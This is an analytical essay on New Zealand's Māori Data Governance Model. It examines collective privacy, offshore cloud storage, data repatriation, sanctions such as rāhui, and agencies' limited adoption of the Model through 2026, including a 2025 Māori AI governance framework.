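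### What individual privacy law misses

Kukutai and colleagues argue that the Privacy Act 2020 does not address harm to groups because it covers only information about individuals. Genomic data, like a genealogy (whakapapa), also describes a person's relatives. If an insurer learned from a genetic study that members of one hapū had a higher risk of some disease, it could charge all of them more without knowing who had taken part.

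Profiling can do similar damage with ordinary records. Analysts sort people into clusters by behaviour and assign each cluster a risk level, which an agency then uses to decide how to treat everyone in it. Māori may be over-represented in a high-risk cluster even when the analysts leave out ethnicity, as in the 2010 report on offenders.

One of the Model's cases shows the uses and limits of the individual approach. The Independent Police Conduct Authority and the Privacy Commissioner investigated three complaints that police had stopped young Māori in public and photographed them. They concluded in 2022 that the photographs were not necessary for a lawful policing purpose, and that many officers had wrongly believed consent was enough without one. The Privacy Act therefore protected these young people as individuals, but it has no obvious way to weigh the effect on a community whose teenagers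 expect to be photographed by police. The Act does require the Commissioner to take account of cultural perspectives on privacy, and Kukutai and colleagues describe this requirement as its only direct opening for Māori concerns.

Agencies often rely on removing names and other identifiers to protect people's privacy. The Model cites research showing that people can very likely be re-identified even in datasets covering tens of millions. The risk rises with each extra detail, and a small iwi may be recognisable as a group even when none of its members can be identified. Deleting the iwi column makes individuals harder to identify, but the file is still Māori data and the agency owes the group the same duties.

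The first key action under Pou 4 is to identify datasets with a collective privacy dimension. Officials then have to work out what would count as a collective privacy violation, because the Model raises this only as a guiding question. They would also need to know who could complain on a group's behalf. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, already has a guardianship licence that protects the Māori-language data people access through its app. A licence like this lets a group set conditions without waiting for privacy law to recognise groups.

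### The case for storing data overseas

Since 2016, the government has told agencies under its Cloud First policy to use public cloud services, which are computing services rented from a large shared provider, in preference to their own machines. New Zealand had no major cloud provider at the time, so much of the data went to Australia. The Model says that Māori data should stay onshore wherever possible and practicable, and that Māori should take part in deciding where it is kept. It cites a similar recommendation from the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy.

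The agencies had serious reasons for storing data offshore. Stats NZ's *Offshoring New Zealand Government Data* (2021) presents the views of eight of them alongside an analysis by Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague, commissioned by the Data Iwi Leaders Group.

| Issue | Agencies' case for Amazon and Microsoft offshore | Culnane and Teague's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection is built in and certified to international standards | Foreign services are probably stronger, but local ones are not inherently insecure and are improving |
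| Reliability | Local providers had recent outages | Losing an undersea cable could cut access to data overseas |
| Disasters | Local storage without an offshore backup is exposed to natural disasters | A local provider can keep encrypted backups overseas |
| Access by the provider's staff | Local providers are less open about who has access | Any cloud provider has practical control, and local ones are probably easier to oversee |
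| Cost | Large providers have economies of scale | The comparison should include the cost of bandwidth |

The agencies themselves preferred local services on speed, jurisdiction and the risk of being locked in to one supplier. Culnane and Teague's replies weaken the case for offshoring but don't defeat it, since they concede that the big providers are probably ahead on security. In the 2022 paper that RNZ covered, Tahu Kukutai, the Model's lead author, claimed only that offshoring is "not nearly as overwhelmingly advantageous" as the government suggested. The evidence supports that claim, but not a much stronger one.

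The point about encrypted backups applies well to storage but less to processing, because software usually has to decrypt data to work on it. Agencies also use many online tools that run overseas. As Stats NZ pointed out, an agency that decides to buy one is in effect deciding where data goes, even if nobody treats the purchase that way.

Onshore storage mattered less to the Māori interviewees for the same study than it does in the Model. They thought where data should be kept depended on the data, and cared most about who decided. One proposed "islands" inside a Microsoft data centre, each holding one group's treasured data under that group's guardianship.

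Te Tumu Paeroa, the office of the Māori Trustee, which administers land for Māori owners, has taken a similar approach. It spent more than two years writing a Māori data sovereignty framework for its move to Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft's *Cloud agreement enables more sustainable innovation with Māori land*. This is Microsoft's own publicity, so it is weak evidence of how well the framework works, but it does show that a Māori-led organisation can weigh the same risks and still choose a foreign provider.

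### Why a local data centre is not enough

Microsoft and Amazon have since opened data centres in New Zealand. Moving a ministry's files from Sydney to Auckland takes them out of reach of Australian laws that apply to data stored there, including a 2018 act that the Model mentions. American law can still apply, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel a company under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. The law firm Buddle Findlay gives the same warning in *New Zealand Based Data Centres*. Because the CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls the data, the Model favours Māori-owned storage over merely local storage.

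To show the scale of the risk, Kukutai and colleagues report that Microsoft received 27,809 legal demands for consumer data in the first half of 2021, and that 21,417 of these sought data stored outside the United States. The second figure looks like a mistake. Microsoft's total covered requests from police forces worldwide, and 6,392 of them came from the United States, which leaves exactly 21,417 from other countries, such as Brazil, France and Germany. The Model seems to have mistaken these for requests for data stored outside the United States.

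Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* records 5,560 demands from American police for consumer data in the first half of 2024, including only 52 warrants for content stored outside the United States. A ministry is more like what Microsoft calls an enterprise customer. Out of 190 enterprise requests worldwide in the second half of 2025, Microsoft gave American police content belonging to three non-US customers whose data was stored outside the United States. None of the 190 led Microsoft to disclose a business or public-sector customer's content from Azure, its main cloud platform.

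These counts leave out national security orders, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. Even so, ordinary American police work seems to pose a small risk to New Zealand government files. But the sovereignty objection does not depend on how often police demand data. If a demand came, Microsoft would try to redirect the police to its customer, the government agency, and an iwi with rights in the data might never hear of it.

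Encryption may matter more here than location. The CLOUD Act does not oblige companies to decrypt data, so a provider without the keys can hand over only scrambled files. If an iwi held the keys itself, an archive that nobody needs to process would be fairly well protected even in an American company's building. The second key action under Pou 4 calls for tools to assess the risks of storing data offshore, or onshore with a global provider, and these tools should certainly cover who holds the keys.

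Government policy now partly addresses where Māori data should be kept. In *Refreshing the Cloud First policy and strengthening cloud adoption* (April 2023), the New Zealand Cabinet kept its preference for public cloud but agreed that information classified as RESTRICTED should move to New Zealand data centres over time, where a suitable service exists. This rule covers Māori data only if it is classified as RESTRICTED. For Māori data as such, agencies must consider accountability, ethics, transparency and collaboration. Digital.govt.nz's *Māori interests in public cloud* explains collaboration as involving iwi and Māori in decisions about sensitivity and storage location. In June 2026 the page still listed the fuller guidance as coming soon.

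### Access and open data

Kukutai and colleagues compare access to data with a pōwhiri, the ceremony in which visitors make their intentions clear before their hosts welcome them. They divide access into three stages: getting into a system, navigating it, and leaving with something that meets the need.

The later stages matter for Māori Land Court records, some of which exist only on paper in local offices. A family tracing how it lost its land has to go there, photograph the pages and build its own database. It then needs specialist software to link the results to maps, and has to pay for individual land titles to fill the gaps. An agency that looked only at the first stage could call these records accessible, because anybody may read them. The first key action under Pou 5 is to remove such barriers, including fees.

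Open data, which anyone may use or share, raises the concern of too much access. Agencies currently decide which datasets to publish. Under the Model, the relevant Māori rights-holder would have to give permission before any dataset involving Māori data became open. The Model also separately bans publishing files of individual records without Māori permission. Files that have been through standard confidentiality treatment are exempt from that ban, but not from the rule on open data. Because the Model defines Māori data so broadly, the open data rule could delay many harmless national tables unless agencies also had an agreed list of low-risk releases. Data that needs permission can still be made public, however, and Te Whata already puts iwi statistics on a public website.

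The remaining key action is to give Māori a fair share of the benefits of using Māori data. This covers income from commercial products as well as non-monetary gains from research. The Model casts doubt on projects whose only benefit is a better understanding of some problem, because that benefit may never reach the people the data came from. It does not propose a formula for dividing income.

### Giving data back

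Repatriation can be partial or full. In a partial return, an iwi gets a copy and the agency keeps the original. Ngāti Tiipa, for example, collected digital copies of colonial land records from four official sources and put them to its own use. In a full return, the agency hands over the data, deletes its backups, and asks for temporary access if it needs the data again. It may keep a copy only with Māori consent, perhaps for disaster recovery.

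Kukutai and colleagues expect data sharing to come first, while iwi build the capacity to look after the data they receive, but insist that sharing must not become the endpoint. An independent organisation could hold data for groups that are not ready to look after their own.

The Public Records Act 2005 restricts full return because it bars agencies from destroying or transferring public records without the Chief Archivist's authority. A ministry could not delete its copies just because it had agreed to with an iwi. The Model cites a provision that lets the minister approve an iwi or hapū repository to hold public archives. The records would then be in Māori custody, but they would presumably remain public archives with legal duties attached. For a full return in the Model's sense, the Chief Archivist would also have to authorise the disposal, or the law would have to change.

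Returning data would also work much better for some kinds than for others. A department could return a recording of an elder that it no longer uses without affecting any service. The ministry could not give up a benefit record, because it needs the record to make the next payment. Iwi affiliation is a harder case. Some people argue that agencies should not hold it at all, yet the census tables on Te Whata exist because Stats NZ can link affiliation to the rest of a person's answers. If Stats NZ gave up its copy, an independent Māori body would have to do that linking.

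The key actions are milder than this discussion suggests. Under Pou 5, repatriation appears only in the guiding questions, not in the key actions. The only key action on returning data, under Pou 3, is to return unused data "where possible and appropriate".

### Standards, harm registers and rāhui

Pou 7 begins with data quality. Kukutai and colleagues want Māori to help define standards for Māori data, so that agencies collect it consistently and iwi can combine figures from different sources. Standards alone are not enough. The health system has had to record ethnicity since the mid-1990s and has had detailed protocols since 2004, but its data on Māori still has significant errors, which make any analysis or algorithm that uses it less reliable for Māori. Agencies should measure data quality for Māori separately, because a good national average can hide these errors.

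Under the Māori Data Governance Model, agencies should keep harm registers, similar to the risk registers employers keep for workplace safety, that record actual and potential damage from their use of data, including damage to groups. Each agency should make at least one person responsible for the security of Māori data and publish that person's details. It should also list the Māori data it holds and the third parties that receive it. The key actions for agencies are to monitor and report harms, and to be able to show what they have done to handle Māori data safely.

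The most distinctive sanction is rāhui, a temporary restriction under tikanga, such as closing a stretch of coast to fishing. If an agency acted in bad faith, the data would go into a "vault" for a time and the agency could not use it. Māori would decide what triggers this and how to restore balance afterwards. For a research database, rāhui could deter misuse more than a modest fine, because the agency would lose the data it wants. It would be dangerous for live hospital records, and the Model does not specify how to treat data that people's care depends on.

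Stats NZ can ban researchers who break the IDI's rules, and those researchers can also be prosecuted, but Kukutai and colleagues consider existing sanctions inadequate. They cite a media investigation that counted 24 breaches between 2015 and 2018, and 79 between 2018 and November 2022. Most were minor, and none breached an individual's privacy. The number of users was also growing, so the increase does not prove that researchers became more careless. The figures are better evidence that the rules get broken than that the penalties are too weak.

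Under the Privacy Act, an agency that refuses to comply with a notice from the Privacy Commissioner faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is very little for a government department. The Privacy Amendment Act 2025 left that maximum unchanged, but it added a notification rule that was still undecided when the Model appeared. Since 1 May 2026, an agency that collects personal information from a third party has generally had to tell the person concerned. One exception covers research and statistics, so the rule does little about the IDI. The rule also doesn't require agencies to get consent or to notify groups.

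A much more serious failure than the IDI breaches came to light after the Model was published. Stats NZ engaged a Māori organisation, Te Pou Matakana, to help reach an extra 10,000 Māori households for the 2023 census, and the work brought in 40,000 forms, according to The Spinoff's *A massive wake up call*. Allegations followed that some of the information had been misused. The official inquiry did not examine whether this was true, but it found that Stats NZ had relied on a "high trust model" without the required certificates of confidentiality, which limited the options for redress, according to the Public Service Commission's *Letter to Mr Mark Sowden*. Stats NZ staff had raised serious concerns that the agency did not adequately address. Stats NZ apologised in February 2025.

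The inquiry also found that Stats NZ, Health NZ and the Ministry of Health could not be sure that service providers were meeting the privacy terms of their agreements (Public Service Commission, 2025). A named officer with the authority to act on staff warnings might have helped, as might a register of who was receiving the data. The case also matters for decentralisation, because community organisations that take on data work need training, contracts and checks too. The Model applies its accountability rules to contractors, but it covers what agencies owe Māori in much more detail than how Māori organisations should answer to the people whose data they hold.

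## What would give the Model force, and how far have agencies adopted it?

The Model relies on its authority layer to keep the eight pou from becoming voluntary guidance. According to Kukutai and colleagues, Māori participants in the 2020 meetings wanted far more than voluntary principles and did not want another advisory committee.

### A steward for Māori data

New Zealand has a Government Chief Data Steward, who sets the direction for data management across government. The Public Service Commissioner assigns the role, historically to the chief executive of Stats NZ. Kukutai and colleagues say Stats NZ is well placed to lead the Model's implementation but has "neither the mana nor the mandate" to exercise authority over Māori data. Both can be true if Stats NZ does the administrative work and someone else makes the decisions.

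A Chief Māori Data Steward would help agencies apply the Model, direct investment, hold agencies to account for misuse and set expectations for private companies. Many people at the 2020 meetings wanted the role to rank equally with the existing data steward's, with comparable funding and staff and a work plan that Māori determine. The role would cover digital systems as well as data, because the Government Chief Digital Officer, who sets digital policy and standards, works in a different department from the existing data steward. A steward for data alone would have no say over the server that holds a genealogy, even if they could decide how agencies classify it.

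Kukutai and colleagues doubt that another leadership role inside an existing department would be enough. They suggest that an independent statutory entity, or an independent Crown entity like the Privacy Commissioner, might be most effective. Its structure should follow tikanga rather than copy a government department, and it should answer mainly to the Māori world.

Such an entity would need its own Act, which would prevent a minister from reassigning its work, though Parliament could still repeal the Act. The Model's two examples of existing statutory entities were Te Mātāwai, which works to revitalise the Māori language, and Te Aka Whai Ora, the Māori Health Authority. Parliament abolished the Authority in 2024, two years after creating it.

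### Powers that already exist

Binding standards could come much sooner than a new entity. Under section 57 of the Public Service Act 2020, a system leader (an official who coordinates one subject across government) can set standards with a minister's approval. Chief executives must then ensure their agencies implement any that apply to them. In 2023 there were four mandated data standards, for dates of birth, people's names, street addresses, and gender and sex. Officials had identified ethnicity, iwi affiliation, Māori descent and Māori business as subjects for later standards.

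The planned standards were modest. If every agency recorded iwi affiliation in the same way, an iwi could combine figures from schools and hospitals, but the standard would not settle who may see those figures. To give force to much of the Model, section 57 standards would have to cover matters such as consent and storage, and a minister could refuse to approve those standards. Kukutai and colleagues leave open whether an independent entity could issue section 57 standards itself or would need a system leader inside government to issue them on its behalf.

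Their other policy options include:

- a ban on sending particular kinds of Māori data offshore
- public registers of breaches and harms
- privacy assessments that take tikanga into account
- audits and regulatory inspections
- conditions in procurement contracts, for example for cloud services

They would also write the Model into the performance agreements of chief executives in key agencies, and have the Treasury consider compliance when it assesses budget bids. The budget proposal might be the most effective, since a ministry that ignored the Model would risk losing funding for its next project. An offshoring ban would probably meet the most resistance, because agencies have argued for using foreign cloud services. The NZ Herald reported that the iwi leaders wanted the government to invest in local services instead.

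### What the law provides

Several Acts give Māori some standing over government data, although each has limits.

| Law | Relevant provision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data and Statistics Act 2022, section 14 | The Government Statistician must recognise Māori interests in collecting, managing and using data, and foster Māori capability | The duty falls on one official, who must recognise interests but need not share decisions |
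| Privacy Act 2020, section 21 | The Privacy Commissioner must take account of cultural perspectives on privacy | The Act protects individuals |
| Public Service Act 2020, section 14 | The public service must support the Crown's relationships with Māori and develop its ability to engage with them | Māori gain no specific rights over data |
| Digital Identity Services Trust Framework legislation, a bill when the Model was written | Treaty provisions shape a governing board and a Māori advisory group | It covers only digital identity services |

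Kukutai and colleagues conclude that no existing law fully provides for Māori data rights. They would prefer a law made specifically for Māori data sovereignty, because otherwise they expect Māori will have to keep seeking amendments to one Act after another. They cite the 2017 Act that made the Whanganui River a legal person as evidence that New Zealand can legislate in unfamiliar ways. But that Act dealt with one river, whereas a law using the Model's broad definition of Māori data would affect almost every large government database. Such a law would also need support from several parties, as the participants in 2020 recognised.

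A privacy code would be quicker. The Privacy Commissioner can issue codes that tighten, relax or adapt the Act's principles for particular kinds of information, and Kukutai and colleagues suggest one for Māori data. Some groundwork exists in the Māori Data Privacy Framework that West describes, which is based on concepts including mana (authority) and tapu (restriction). Researchers have tried it out with the hapū Ngāti Tiipa, and the trial suggested that hapū and whānau would need more resources to apply it. Because a code would still have to work within an Act about personal information, it would probably be easier for it to make agencies consider effects on a hapū than to give the hapū enforceable rights.

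The Commissioner has since used the power in a narrower field, issuing the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, which requires organisations to consider the cultural effects on Māori before they use technologies such as facial recognition. In July 2026 the Commissioner said that privacy protection must go together with recognition of Māori perspectives on data (Tukaki, 2026, *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data*), but this is a statement of principle and falls well short of a Māori data code.

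### What the government has done since 2023

Calls for a steward predate the Model. In its submission on the bill that became the Data and Statistics Act 2022, Te Mana Raraunga asked Parliament to establish a Māori Chief Data Steward and to describe data as a taonga. Kukutai and colleagues were still arguing for a steward a year after the Act passed.

There was little sign of binding Māori authority by late 2025. West wrote that November that uptake of Māori data frameworks was voluntary and depended largely on the organisations that already controlled the data. Some had expressed interest, but often without a concrete strategy, funding or accountability. West warned that these aspirations could remain symbolic without mandatory standards and Māori leadership in governance structures. West would probably not have written this if a steward with real powers were in office. However, West was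 discussing Māori frameworks in general, so the account doesn't rule out a narrow mandatory standard on something like iwi affiliation.

Cabinet's position on AI gives some idea of which proposals could succeed. Taiuru (2025), in *My View*, reports that Cabinet chose a light-touch approach, regulating further only to unlock innovation or address acute risks. It also preferred existing mechanisms to a standalone AI Act, and the government's AI framework for the public sector is not binding. This is a bigger obstacle to a new data sovereignty law than to section 57 standards or a privacy code, because the mechanisms for those already exist.

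Politicians have also contested the wider idea of treating Māori separately. A Cabinet Office circular of September 2024, *Needs-based Service Provision*, tells agencies not to assume need from ethnicity, and to make an analytical case before targeting services at an ethnic group. The circular covers services rather than data governance, but an official could easily use the same reasoning to ask why Māori data should have its own rules.

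The Model's answer would be that its claim rests on te Tiriti, an agreement with iwi and hapū, not on Māori being needier than anyone else. Agencies would also struggle to make the analytical case called for in the circular without good data on Māori. Kirikowhai Mikaere, who co-wrote the Model, told RNZ in 2025 that Māori data sovereignty was about "distinction" in a global market rather than restriction, and that New Zealand could become known for ethical AI. This commercial argument may persuade exporters, but it does not answer someone who objects to separate rules on principle.

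The Treaty Principles Bill could have weakened the legal basis more directly by redefining the principles that courts and officials draw from the Treaty. Te Mana Raraunga argued in February 2025 that this would undermine Māori data sovereignty. Parliament voted the bill down in April.

### The census release

The clearest practical change came through the Mana Ōrite agreement with Stats NZ. In May 2024 Te Whata, the iwi data platform, published Māori data from the first release of the 2023 census. According to RNZ's *What the Census tells us about the Māori population* (2024), this was the first time census data had been released on a platform the government did not own. Kumara Vine's *Census release on Te Whata important milestone for iwi data* reports that Rāhui Papa, chair of Te Kāhui Raraunga, called the release "an important step in the implementation" of the Model. Mark Sowden, then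 the Government Statistician, said Stats NZ looked forward to doing the same with larger releases later that year.

This gave an iwi organisation a role in publishing official statistics, and iwi did not have to wait for Stats NZ to produce their figures. But Stats NZ still holds the individual records, so the added control over presentation and timing is much less than the authority Kukutai and colleagues have in mind.

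### Guidance, strategies and summaries

Most other uptake consists of mentions of the Model in documents. Stats NZ invited Mikaere to present it in late 2023, and data.govt.nz's *Māori Data Governance and Māori data aspirations* (2023) records 60 people attending in person and 100 online, the series' highest attendance to that point. A data.govt.nz project page lists "refining, testing and implementing" the Model as ongoing, but the latest completed step dates from May 2021, so the entry may well describe plans from before the Model appeared.

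The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Māori data*, part of the government's information-sharing standard, refers agencies to the Model. It accepts that Māori data needs special protection and that the Crown must protect taonga. But it says only that agencies "should consider" how their practices reflect Māori rights over information, so an agency could consider those rights, decide against them and still comply. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI*, which covers generative AI, lists the Model as recommended reading.

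Official wording also varies on the Model's central premise. *Māori Data and AI*, data.govt.nz's introductory guidance for businesses, says that "for many Māori" data is a taonga and subject to Māori governance. The digital officer's page attributes the belief to Māori in general and derives a Crown duty from it, while the guidance gives businesses no comparable obligation.

MFAT, the foreign ministry, has done more than cite the Model. Its August 2024 strategy defines Māori data and includes its own framework, a governance group and a roadmap. The governance group is probably the most important part, because a standing group can decide what happens to particular data, while guidance only lists things for officials to consider. How much power the ministry has given up depends on whether the group's members answer to iwi or to the ministry, and whether they can refuse a proposed use.

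Te Papa, the national museum, refers to Te Kāhui Raraunga's work in the June 2025 version of its AI policy (Te Papa, 2025). The policy treats Māori data governance as implicit in the museum's existing principle of Mana Taonga, which concerns the relationship between treasures and their communities. The board had not yet approved this version.

In the private sector, Payments NZ's *Māori Data Governance Pou* (2024) summarises all eight pou for the payments industry. It explains, for instance, that building data skills includes understanding cultural safety and "cultural tax", the extra unpaid work that organisations expect of Māori staff. Bank staff can learn about the Model from this summary, but it does not commit banks to adopting it. Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga's *Māori data innovation features world stage* (2025) reports that the Model has also attracted attention overseas, including at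 the UN-sponsored Istanbul Innovation Days, though this does not show that New Zealand agencies use it.

Some evidence suggests that little has changed inside organisations. ARANZ's *Webinar series*, a notice from the national archives and records association for a workshop in March 2026, summarises findings that Karaitiana Taiuru obtained through official information requests. Most of the organisations had no working definition of Māori data, and no local council had implemented any Māori data governance framework. The notice advertises training in a framework for fixing these problems, so it is not a neutral source. Councils also fall outside the Model's main scope. Still, the finding about definitions fits the Ministry of Social Development's admission in 2025 that it did not yet have one.

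### Turning the pou into a checklist

Health researchers have gone furthest in turning the Model into something people can fill in. In *The Māori Health Data Governance Model*, Kremer, Crengle and colleagues (2025) found the original thorough but too high-level for everyday use in health. The criticism is fair, though Kukutai and colleagues had deliberately left such detail to agencies. Kukutai also co-wrote the health study.

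One researcher went through the eight pou and drafted a checklist, keeping the priorities and key actions. The team then took example questions from the Model, the Waitangi Tribunal's health inquiry, national ethics guidelines and the CARE principles. Team members with experience in Māori data governance and health equity commented on a first version and refined a second. The checklist has 11 items, each with prompts. Researchers using it have to describe, for example, how they will protect Māori health data at every stage, how they collect ethnicity data and that data's limitations. If they cannot include Māori participation, they have to explain why and what they will do about it.

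The checklist also includes naming a chief Māori health data steward for each project. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that projects do not routinely appoint one, that the role would need funding and paid time, and that the people approached may already have too much to do. A steward could improve a single study but would have no authority over the hospital database the study draws on.

The adaptation left out some of the Model. The original Pou 5 covers "access, sharing and repatriation", while the checklist's heading is "Data access and sharing". The only item under that heading is a question about how the data will contribute to health equity or better experiences of care. A project could achieve either without giving any data back.

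Kremer and colleagues say they did their study because the Model "has yet to be meaningfully implemented within health settings". This is a judgement by people who know the field, including one author who works at Health New Zealand. They did not survey hospitals or research groups to measure implementation. They also did not test the checklist on a live project, so it is unclear whether it changes what researchers do or only adds a form to the ethics application.

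The Model seems at least specific enough to audit a system against. In an earlier exercise, Sterling and colleagues used it to write 24 criteria for auditing the COVID Tracer app, and West reports that the app met seven, partly met eight and failed nine. The app came out before the Model, so its score doesn't measure adoption. An auditor with legal powers could use the same kind of test on current systems.

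### The 2025 AI framework

Te Kāhui Raraunga added a Māori AI governance framework in October 2025. It keeps the Model's premise that Māori data is a taonga and applies it to AI systems, which agencies may buy ready-made and which can change once in use. RNZ reports that the framework's safeguards include regular monitoring for bias, clear accountability, openness about how agencies use algorithms, and the ability to change or stop using a system if prejudice or stereotyping emerges.

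The last of these, the ability to leave a system, usefully adds to the Model's three minimum rights over algorithms. The right to question a system is much less useful if the agency has signed a long contract and has no other way to process its cases. To be able to leave, an agency would need to negotiate exit terms before buying the system, keep its data in a form another supplier could use, and perhaps retain staff who could do the work without it. The safeguard therefore depends largely on procurement, which the Model had already identified as a lever.

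Mikaere also told RNZ that people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in developing AI. Mikaere wants people to ask about this before they hand over data or images, and pointed to Denmark's proposal to give people stronger protection against deepfakes of their face or voice. The framework is meant for ordinary New Zealanders as well as agencies.

Te Kāhui Raraunga wants agencies to build the framework into their existing policies. It also asks the government to overhaul the Algorithm Charter, create a public register of algorithms, set up an independent monitoring body, and adopt a single AI policy across the public service, with related data standards. Most of this again depends on someone having the power to make agencies comply.

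*The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, by johnielb, found no public sign that the government had considered creating a dedicated body to oversee the Charter, although the Charter's first-year review had recommended considering one. The Government Chief Digital Officer has appointed an expert advisory panel on AI, but the panel has no oversight powers. The officer has also committed to a central AI register by 2027, which could meet part of the request if it is public and covers older statistical models as well as newer AI. A register limited to what agencies call AI might leave out models like the school Equity Index, which affects far more Māori children than most chatbots do.

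The Human Rights Commission has since made a similar call for AI governance based on human rights and te Tiriti. In August 2026 a spokesperson for Paul Goldsmith, the minister for the public service and digitising government, told 1News (*HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI*, 2026) that Goldsmith had received the Commission's report and would consider its recommendations "in due course". The government would table its response in Parliament.
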